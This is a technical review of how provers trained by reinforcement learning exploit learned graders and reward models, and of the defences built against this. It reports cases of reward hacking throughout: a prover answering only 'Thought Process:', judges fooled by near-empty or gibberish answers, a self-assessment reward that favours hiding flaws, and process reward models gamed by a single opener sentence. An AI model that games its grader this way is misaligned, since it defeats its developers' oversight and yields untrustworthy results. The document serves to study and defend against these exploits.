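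Suppose the verifier catches a particular fatal flaw with probability c and otherwise gives the proof full marks. Admitting the flaw earns an average reward of 0.24c + 0.76(1 − c), and hiding it earns 1 − c. The difference is 0.24(2c − 1), so the self-assessment reward favours hiding any flaw that the verifier catches less than half the time.

### Labels for harder proofs

As the prover improves, its remaining errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new training examples to keep up. DeepSeek's mathematicians marked these at first, with the verifier suggesting possible faults. The team then automated the marking:

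1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the check examines the criticism m times, and the criticism stands if most of those examinations confirm it.
3. If at least k of the lowest-scoring analyses stand, the proof gets that lowest score as its label. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, it gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

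This procedure had entirely replaced human marking by the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

The method works because finding a fault is harder than confirming one, and repeated attempts make finding it more likely. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 53%. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, every proof with that flaw gets a label of 1, and the next round trains the verifier to accept it.

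Checkability training used an answer key to prevent this. DeepSeek's labels come from using the same verifier more carefully, so they can correct for flaws it misses occasionally but not for those it misses consistently. Discarding disputed proofs may also remove some of the most useful examples, those with flaws that only one or two analyses found.

### Restricting the reward or retraining the verifier

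The two companies' defences differ mainly in how long an exploit can keep working after the prover finds it. MiniMax's grader is frozen, so an exploit works for the rest of the run unless somebody intervenes, and the grader must therefore be hard to fool from the start. DeepSeek's verifier can learn to reject the exploit in the next round if the labelling procedure recognises the flaw.

MiniMax's training judges came from outside the M series and may make different mistakes from its prover. DeepSeek started each prover from the verifier's parameters, and from the second round on it started the verifier from a model that could both write and verify proofs. Kirchner's team suspected that a verifier as capable as its prover makes mistakes the prover can easily imitate, which would be a particular concern for models as closely related as DeepSeek's.

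The two approaches can be combined. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a verifier with a check on its criticisms that also uses expert marks, then accepted a proof only if all eight separate passes accepted it. The verifier outscored GPT-5.5 on a fixed, held-out set of proofs, but this does not show how it would perform against a prover trained on its verdicts.

With their search systems, DeepSeekMath-V2 and M3 each scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and M3 scored 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. These scores show that training on a learned grader can produce strong provers, but they are weaker evidence that the grader is sound, because a system can write many bad proofs and still submit a good one. Shao and colleagues do report that when their model failed to solve a problem fully, it typically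 identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Both companies ran and reported their own evaluations. DeepSeek also compared its prover with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems and graded the proofs with its own verifier. The prover had been trained to score well with that verifier and the other models had not, so some of its lead may reflect the kinds of proofs the verifier scores highly.

### What an independent test would need

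An outsider could start testing these graders with Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written proofs with each step marked right or wrong, described in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). That would measure false acceptances and false rejections on ordinary proofs. Testing soundness would also require a new attack like those Kirchner's team ran. DeepSeek published its model, so anyone with enough computing power could attack it. MiniMax did not name the outside models it used as judges, so nobody else can rebuild its training grader exactly.

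Reliable labels would be the main expense. A panel of judges from different developers is better than a single second judge, but people would still need to check its work, given the errors in MiniMax's published cases. An evaluator would need to mark roughly 300 proofs from early in training and 300 from late in training to reliably distinguish a rate of 2.9% from one of 8.0%.

A tester could label some proofs as flawed without an expert, because any proof of a false statement must contain an error. The tester could change known theorems until they are false and reward a sneaky prover whenever the grader accepts a proof of one. The grader might learn to spot false statements without reading the proofs closely, so the test would also need flawed proofs of true statements, and an expert would still have to label those.

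## Near-empty answers that fool judge models, and the attempts to fix them

MiniMax's and DeepSeek's graders had to follow a long argument without an answer key. Many judge models have an easier job because they receive the correct answer along with the question and the prover's response, and only have to decide whether the response reaches that answer. Developers use them because a rule-based checker can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. In 2025, researchers found that many of these judges accept responses that contain no answer.

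### A prover that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The prover's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The trained prover answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:", and most of its other responses were similar openers with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

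The prover had no reason to go back to solving problems, because the bare opener got a higher average reward. Suppose the prover solves 40% of its problems, and the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of ordinary wrong ones. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.41, compared with about 0.9 for the bare opener. The prover would have to solve about 94% of its problems for honest attempts to match that.

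### False positives by judge and by task

Zhao's team then tested ten triggers on judges from several developers. Four were symbols (a blank space and three punctuation marks), and six were openers, three in English and three in other languages. Each trigger served as the whole response to every question in five test sets, so every acceptance was a false positive. These are the rates averaged over the ten triggers, with the worst combination of trigger and test set in the last column:

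| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | NaturalReasoning | All five sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
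| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The first three sets are mathematical, NaturalReasoning contains open questions from many fields, and the fifth set consists of factual and commonsense questions. Other teams trained the last two judges specifically to check answers. General-Verifier looks fairly safe on average, but it accepted one opener on 87% of the AIME problems, and a prover needs only one such trigger.

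The commercial judges in this test have since been replaced by newer ones, so their rates are weak evidence about current products. But the rates show that a judge's general ability did not protect it from being fooled by near-empty answers.

### Why larger judges were not reliably safer

Qwen2.5-72B was fooled about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao's team tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the false-positive rate did not rise or fall steadily with size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate but was nearly useless as a judge. Its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rates rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion.

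The team hypothesizes that the largest judge models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the prover's response. The two would then match whenever the judge solves the question correctly, whatever the prover wrote. Zhou and colleagues saw a related behavior in verifiers that had no answer key.

To test this, Zhao's team removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, so something else must be fooling the judge there. The pattern across tasks also supports this explanation for only some models. A judge that solves the questions itself should be fooled most on easy ones, as Qwen2.5-72B was, but Claude Sonnet 4 was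 fooled far more often on AIME than on GSM8K.

Withholding the question from the judge is an easy defence for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues caution against it for general questions, where the judge may need the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help either, and majority voting cannot remove errors that recur on every attempt. When Zhao's team used both, with five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

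In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared generative judges, which write out their reasoning, with discriminative judges, which are trained to return a verdict directly. On 471 mathematics problems, they tried 13 kinds of adversarial response, including empty symbols, gibberish, formatting code, assertions that the answer is correct, and instructions addressed to the judge. Generative judges accepted up to 77.9% of the wrong responses of a given kind. Two sizes of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted between 0 and 1.1% of each of six representative kinds.

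Huang's team gives two possible reasons. An attacker can steer the reasoning text that comes before a verdict, and a verifier trained only to separate right from wrong may learn to ignore surface features. The first reason cannot be enough by itself, because Zhao's prompt for general-purpose judges also asked for only a yes or no, and Llama-3-70B still accepted 80.6% of the triggers.

Together, the two studies suggest that a judge needs both special training and a direct verdict to resist near-empty answers. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge have the training but write out an explanation, and both were vulnerable. xVerify and a reward model in Zhao's comparison, both trained on labelled answers to give a direct verdict, resisted. This evidence comes from only a handful of models, which also differ in other ways.

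The studies also report conflicting results for the same model. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the answers in each of Huang's six representative kinds. Different prompts might explain the conflict. Huang's team says it added the question to the prompt for its trained verifiers, which suggests that the general-purpose judges worked without the question. If so, a judge's false-positive rate depends on both the model and its prompt.

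### Training on truncated answers

To fix this, Zhao's team trained judges on examples of near-empty responses. The team started from an existing set of 160,000 responses to questions, labelled right or wrong by Qwen2.5-72B. It sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini writes that solving the problem requires finding the mode, the median and the average. The team labelled these sentences wrong, added them to the original set, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the result.

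None of the ten test triggers appeared in the training data. The hardened 7-billion-parameter judge accepted them 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. For the larger judge, the rates were 0.8% and 5.4%. Agreement with human markers on ordinary answers hardly changed.

Most of this robustness probably came from the original 160,000 examples. The reward model that resisted the triggers in Zhao's comparison had the same starting point as the smaller hardened judge, but another team had trained it on those examples alone. It accepted the triggers only 1.1% of the time, although the judge that labeled its training data accepted them 66.8% of the time. The truncated answers helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the acceptance rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

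A later study makes it possible to check whether the improvement reached new triggers. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used an automatic search to find hundreds of short strings that fool general-purpose judges. The strings resemble text that a language model might write, so a prover could plausibly produce them during training. The team then tried the strings on both reward models, the one with the truncated answers in its training data and the one without:

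| Test set | Zhao's ten triggers, without truncated answers | Zhao's ten triggers, with them | New strings, without truncated answers | New strings, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Multi-subject questions | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

The truncated answers nearly eliminated what was left of the original problem but did almost nothing about the new strings. On these four sets, the fix seems specific to the original problem, though the model is fairly robust. When Li's team appended the strings to a complete wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, neither model accepted any of these answers.

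In this table, a question counts as fooled if any string in the pool fools the judge, so the rates grow with the size of the pool. If each string independently fooled the judge on 5% of questions, ten strings would fool it on 40% and a hundred on over 99%. Li and colleagues report rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of general-purpose judge and test set, but some of their pools held hundreds of strings, while Zhao's held ten. The median rate for a single string in Li's pools was 30.3%. When appended to wrong solutions, the strings reached 27.5% on a small Llama judge and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

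### Hardening on discovered strings

Li's team also used its strings to harden judges. For each judge, it built 10,000 training examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones, which included bare strings, strings inside plausible solutions and ordinary mistakes. It trained the judge on strings found on its own family of models and tested it on strings found on other families. Omni-Judge, for example, is built on Llama. The team tried two recipes, one that sampled strings as they came and one that gave equal weight to nine kinds of string:

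| Judge and recipe | Strings from its own family | Strings from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, not hardened | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge, plain sampling | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge, equal weight to each kind | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, not hardened | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, plain sampling | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, equal weight to each kind | 3.8% | 0.6% |

With plain sampling, Omni-Judge learned to reject every string from its own family but became no better at rejecting strings from other families. Almost all its remaining errors on one test set came from a single kind of string, which imitated the reference answer's label in the judge's prompt and was missing from the training pool. Qwen3-30B, trained the same way but on a pool with a more even mixture of kinds, learned a rule that carried over to other families.

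A balanced selection of ten strings helped Omni-Judge, but a balanced selection of fifty left it worse off than no hardening. The rate on other families was 4.0% with ten strings and 99.9% with fifty. Li's team attributes the difference to two kinds of string that dominated the larger selection. Each selection was tested in one training run, so chance may also have played a part.

Li's team ran two new searches for exploits against the hardened judges. The first looked among each judge's own likely outputs and found none in 50 tries against Omni-Judge or 807 against Qwen3-30B. The second collected 3,954 new strings from two different models and tried them on Omni-Judge. They fooled it 31% of the time after plain sampling and 12.25% after the balanced recipe. The range of 8.75% to 31% that Gupta and Joshi cite covers only the second search.

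The 50 failed attempts against Omni-Judge are weak evidence of robustness, because this kind of search was poor at finding the judge's weaknesses even before hardening, when there were plenty to find. A search of the unhardened judge's own outputs produced 526 apparent successes, but 491 contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. The other 35 each worked on only one question. The 807 failed attempts against Qwen3-30B are stronger evidence, because the same kind of search had fooled the unhardened version on practically every question.

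### Training a new prover against the hardened judge

Every rate so far comes from submitting prepared responses to a judge. Li's team also trained provers against two judges, the original Qwen3-30B and a version hardened with plain sampling. The prover was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that never saw any of the strings. In each run it wrote 8,000 responses to MATH problems over 500 steps, and the team repeated the run ten times with each judge.

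The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the hardened one. A few very bad runs inflate the first figure, and Gupta and Joshi give medians of 168 and 40. Li's team counts a run as collapsed if it has at least 200 false positives. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, and none of the ten with the hardened judge did. The share of rewarded responses that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%, and the prover's accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, but false positives also fell in typical runs.

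The exploits that the provers found during training are the best evidence that hardening also protected the judge against a trigger it wasn't hardened on. With the original judge, 88% of the false positives were completely empty responses. Hardening cut these from 11,594 to 74 across both sets of problems, and Li's team says that training on the discovered strings closed an exploit that the prover had found independently. The defence was still incomplete, because two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge ended in very short responses.

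However, the prover was a weak attacker. When Li's team trained it against Omni-Judge, even the unhardened judge didn't collapse, because the prover never found the strings that fool it, so that run could not show whether hardening worked. The new strings reached 12.25% and 31% on Omni-Judge, so the success in training and the failures in the fresh search come from different judges. Nobody has yet trained a strong prover, starting from the new strings, against either judge.

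A stronger prover also has less incentive to cheat. In three runs against the unhardened Qwen3-30B, a 7-billion-parameter prover produced between 96 and 191 false positives, since it could earn more rewards by solving problems correctly. That advantage would disappear on problems too hard for the prover.

A judge's acceptance rate on prepared responses was a poor predictor of whether it would fail in training. General-Verifier accepted at most 4% of Li's strings, the best result of any judge in the study, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The prover learned to submit unfinished solutions without an answer, and the verifier supplied the missing answers itself and approved the solutions.

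Huang and colleagues found that a judge's results on the fixed test did not reliably predict whether a prover would exploit it in training. DeepSeek's small reasoning model accepted 23.6% of empty symbols in the fixed test, but no prover exploited it in training. A prover did hack a fine-tuned version of the same model, mostly with single symbols or gibberish, even though fine-tuning had cut the acceptance rate for gibberish in the fixed test by about half, from 20.8% to 10.6%.

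The same team's run with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify is the only case where a judge held up in both tests. The reward xVerify gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. However, the prover started from an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with no hint about possible exploits, and a rule-based checker handled the clear cases in most of Huang's experiments, so the run tests xVerify against exploits found by accident more than against a determined attacker.

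## Reward models trained against adversarial attackers

A judge with a reference answer can easily label a near-empty response as wrong. A reward model for open-ended answers has no reference, so a high-scoring answer found by an attacker is not necessarily bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Adv-RM that uses a second reward model. It treats an answer as an exploit when the reward model under attack scores it well and the second one scores it very badly.

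### An attacker that searches for disagreement

The attacker is a language model with 8 billion parameters that trains by reinforcement learning. Let R₁ be the target's score for an answer and R₂ the second model's, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T is the target's average score for the untrained attacker's answers to the same prompt. The attacker earns

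R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The weight λ is between 8 and 12, and C is a large constant that makes answers below the threshold unattractive. These are the rewards for four invented answers, with λ = 10, C = 25 and T = 0:

| Answer | Target's score R₁ | Second model's score R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with high scores from both | 1.0 | 0.9 | −8.0 |
| Average, but overrated by the target | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
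| Bad, with low scores from both | −0.5 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| Bad, but above the target's threshold | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |

Lowering the second model's score by one point increases the attacker's reward ten times as much as raising the target's score by one point. The attacker therefore gradually shifts towards answers that the second model scores very low and the target still scores slightly above average. In a test that used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, the attack succeeded on 93% of prompts. Success dropped to 16% when the two scores had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

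Only extreme disagreement is informative. In the same setup, disagreement had almost no correlation with true reward for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one for the attacker's answers (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues therefore keep an answer only if the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level.

Each answer that passes this filter becomes the rejected answer in a training pair. The preferred answer is an ordinary response to the same prompt with an above-average score from the target. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs, which need no hand labeling, to the original human comparisons. It then retrains the target from scratch and runs a new attacker against it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

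### How long the hardened models lasted

The attack also worked on much larger reward models. Human judges compared 50 pairs of answers for each target and agreed that it had preferred the worse answer in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Meta's Llama 405B, used as a judge, agreed in only 24% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team suspects that the attacker's answers may fool judge models too.

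The first target model rewarded answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked these large models but hardened only models with 8 billion parameters. As measured by judge models, a prover trained on a hardened model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. The prover's best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying overoptimisation. Total computation tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. A simpler method, which uses answers to unrelated prompts as the rejected examples, was highly competitive, though its training runs were less stable.

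The longer training runs are the best evidence of soundness in this study. An ordinary prover only tries to raise its score and has no access to the second model, so it is in effect a new but mild attack. The attack also failed after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence because the new attacker used the same method as the earlier ones.

This method cannot find errors that both reward models share. With the numbers above, a bad answer that both models score at 1 would earn the attacker −9, so training would steer it away from such answers. Hardening mostly teaches the target to reject what the second model already rejects. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also found that adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the provers worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were not varied enough.

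### Typos, swapped words and inserted sentences

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that nobody had tested Adv-RM's hardened models against the standard attacks on language models. They did not test Adv-RM either, but they tested how well five other defences carry over from one attack to another. They ran these tests on reward models and on retrievers and rerankers, the models that find and order documents in a search engine.

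Three of the attacks edit a bad answer until it outscores the good answer to the same prompt. The first duplicates, deletes or moves words and adds typos. The second uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and the third swaps in words that another language model predicts are likely in context. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

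Most of the defences need no human labels, because a typo or a stray sentence should not make an answer better. During training, they simply penalise any rise in the score. These are the attacks' success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters:

| Defence used in training | Typos | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
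| Typos | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD on the model's word representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on either typos or gradient-guided swaps made the other attack harder, but no defence did much to stop plausible word swaps. The editing attacks ran for up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates each, or about 131,000 tries per answer. Plausible swaps still needed more edits against the combined defence, averaging 83 compared with 49 against the undefended model.

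Defences against edits did little against inserted sentences. This is clearest for rerankers, where inserted sentences succeeded 21.1% of the time without a defence, 23.0% after training on typos, 21.8% after training on gradient-guided swaps, and 0.2% after training on inserted sentences. Reward models were less vulnerable to inserted sentences even without a defence, and training them on inserted sentences also gave some protection against edits.

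The 2.33% is the success rate of a random sentence, with no search, so an attacker who could try many sentences would probably succeed far more often. The test sentences were different from the training sentences, so this defence did carry over to new attacks of the same kind.

Tamber and colleagues then trained provers with 8 billion parameters against reward models hardened with the combined defence. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, slightly preferred these provers' answers to those of provers trained on an ordinary reward model (46.3% to 42.6% in one comparison, with the rest ties). The provers also stayed closer to their starting point. The team interprets both results as signs of less reward hacking. However, the preference measures task performance, and the judge is a learned verifier whose own errors could affect the result.

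### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Attacks that insert sentences or swap words leave most of an answer readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that answers stay readable and gave their attacker only the reward model's score.

Language models process text as numbered tokens. The attacker writes an ordinary answer, and a fixed rule replaces each token with a different one, which turns the answer into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write the original tokens that led to high scores. In one version, the rule was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the rule looked up the attacker's token numbers in a different model's vocabulary.

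The main target was a Llama-based reward model that had ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and the team repeated the attack on a similar model based on Qwen. These are the average scores on 100 new prompts, with the share of answers that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in brackets:

| Answers | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
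| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Attacker, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (93%) |
| Attacker, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 (98%) | 16.9 (98%) |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained attacker produced fragments of several languages and repeated programming terms such as "Concat". The answer scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

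Random tokens scored poorly, so the reward models do not simply reward anything unfamiliar. Shuffling alone was not an exploit, because shuffled answers beat GPT-5's only 1% of the time before the attacker was trained. In one version of the attack, answers cut to 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30. A stricter length limit would have blocked that exploit, but a new attacker could have trained under the limit.

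The attack needs no second reward model, because practically everything the attacker submits is gibberish and therefore a bad answer. It shows a worst case, not what ordinary training would produce. A normal prover writes readable text and is usually penalized for moving away from its starting point, a penalty that Zhang and colleagues switched off. They did not test any defence, but suggest training the reward model to resist the gibberish as future work. If the earlier results are a guide, that would probably stop this kind of gibberish but not the readable exploits.

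### Reward models that score each step

Process reward models score each step, which should make it harder to reach a right answer by bad reasoning but also gives the prover more scores to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested process reward models from Skywork and Qwen. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its last score as the reward. The Qwen model is meant to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest score.

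The team first edited existing solutions. Rephrasing them or changing their length moved the reward by less than 0.1 in most cases, but breaking their logic did not reliably lower it. Inserting an unjustified assumption, for example, lowered the average reward from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's.

They then used gradients to find 100 tokens that raised the reward of flawed solutions. Adding these tokens to eight solutions to new problems raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack raised the larger Skywork model's score only from 0.320 to 0.377 and slightly lowered Qwen's. The team thinks Qwen's model resisted because its reward is the lowest step score, so raising one step's score does not help if another step still scores badly.

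Reinforcement learning reversed this result. The team trained a small prover, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on AIME problems using only the process reward. Against Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The prover had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the minimum score was perfect. Using the minimum score had protected the model from the gradient attack, but it made the model easy for a prover to exploit.

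Against Skywork's smaller model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. This run is the source of a figure cited by Gupta and Joshi, that 43% of one policy's reward gain vanished once its answers were rephrased. On new problems, the untrained prover's answers earned 0.246 on average and the trained prover's earned 0.641. After rephrasing that kept the mathematics the same, the trained prover's answers earned 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on style was therefore

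(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% of the extra reward the "content component", but accuracy stayed close to zero, so the content that earned it was mostly wrong. The prover was also very weak at competition problems, so, like Wen's provers with shortened stories, it had little chance of earning rewards with correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe another run, in a study led by Agrawal, in which training on a process reward model cut a small prover's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. The exploit did not occur when the process reward applied only to problems where every attempt had failed.

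*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions using edits that should not affect correctness. Two of the models were most sensitive to where a step appeared, and two others to padding with extra steps. The model that did best on ordinary solutions could do worse on edited ones. These edits were simple and did not adapt to the model, so they give only a lower bound on what a prover could exploit.

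### Planting errors in correct steps

If process reward models miss subtle errors, a developer can train another model to write them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) call this method APRM in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. A generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution. The generator earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of its training examples are correct steps, and the other half are errors by current and earlier generators. The earlier generators' errors are included so that the reward model does not forget old exploits.

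A program decides whether a rewritten step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers, nouns and order of operations with the reference. This avoids the cost of human labels, but the program could mark a valid step as wrong if it is phrased unusually. The generator would then earn +1 whenever the reward model correctly accepted such a step, and the reward model would learn to reject valid reasoning.

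Juneja and colleagues also claim that their training converges. It penalises each player for moving away from its starting point, rewards varied output, and updates both players with an optimiser designed for games. The optimiser moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which dampens the circling seen in GANs. In the θψ game with steps of 0.1, it would bring the players to about 0.73 from the equilibrium after 63 steps, while ordinary gradient steps would take them out to 1.37.

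The convergence proof assumes that if each player's own objective has a single peak for any fixed opponent, the whole game settles down. This does not hold in general. Suppose two players choose numbers a and b, and their rewards are

kab − (τ/2)a² and kab − (τ/2)b².

Each player's best reply is k/τ times the other's number. If k is larger than τ, each answers the other with a bigger number and they never settle. This escalation cannot happen in a game where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. APRM's rewards are not exact opposites, so convergence also requires strong enough penalties. In a footnote, the team concedes that its existence proof concerns the players' probabilities, not the networks' parameters, and it does not claim that its training finds the equilibrium. The original GAN proof had the same gap.

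The main result is an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing process reward model. The team did not train the solvers. At each step, a solver wrote up to five candidates and the process reward model guided the choice among them. This test measures task performance under very light selection, so it is weak evidence that the hardened model would withstand reinforcement learning or a new generator.

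The size of the gain is also uncertain. For the solver Gemma-3-27B, the paper reports an average of 72.6 for the strongest competitor, even though another method that scored lower than that competitor on four of the five tests averages 80.2. Simple averages over the five tests put APRM ahead by 1.8 to 2.9 points for the four solvers in the main comparison. The improvement appears real but smaller than the headline figure.

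### Correcting the verifier while the attack continues

Adv-RM gets its labels from a second reward model, and APRM gets them from a comparison with a reference. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested what happens when the labels are true. Each problem required a short program built from six arithmetic operations, such as adding one or doubling. The true reward was the share of eight test cases that the program passed. The learned verifier estimated this share from which operations the program contained and which were next to each other, without running the program.

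The attacker was a simple search. At each of 250 steps, it tried 16 small changes to its current program and moved to the one with the highest score. Against a frozen verifier, it found an exploit within about 15 steps and stayed there. In another condition, the team ran 25 of the attacker's programs every 25 steps and retrained the verifier on the results. These were the final true rewards over 40 tasks:

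| Verifier | True reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, frozen | 0.178 |
| Learned, repeatedly corrected | 0.297 |
| Sound (runs the program) | 0.869 |

Correcting the learned verifier raised the true reward by 67%, but only to about a third of what a sound verifier achieved. The learned verifier had accurate labels for the attacker's programs, but its inputs were too crude to predict what a program does, so more labels would not fix the problem. Strong search is harmless in itself, since the same search that exploited the learned verifier found good programs when it used the sound one.

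Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the test with ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and three attackers, one of which moved away from corrected regions after each retraining. The frozen verifier overestimated the attackers' programs by 0.26 to 0.28, and the corrected one by 0.04 or less. Against the evasive attacker, correction raised the true reward from 0.206 to 0.279. Against the simple search, correction at first brought no gain (0.207 and 0.211). The team traced this to the attacker comparing new scores with outdated ones. After they fixed the problem, the corrected verifier did better (0.282), but they counted the original result as a failure of their registered test.

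In these experiments, corrections to the verifier continued throughout as the attackers adapted, so the results do not show how well a corrected verifier would hold up after a developer stopped correcting it.

The kind of correction also matters. In a separate test with judge models that graded code, adjusting the judge's scores to match the true results on average cut the scoring error by about 30%. But the adjustment could not change which program ranked highest, and it made the judge overrate the most misleading programs even more.

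The most realistic experiment used reinforcement learning. A prover with 1.5 billion parameters wrote Python programs for 400 steps, and its reward came from a simple model that the team had first trained on 1,600 tested programs. In two of the runs, the team retrained this reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the prover's latest programs, which either a language model judged or the team actually ran:

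| Reward | Final proxy reward | Final true reward | Best true reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

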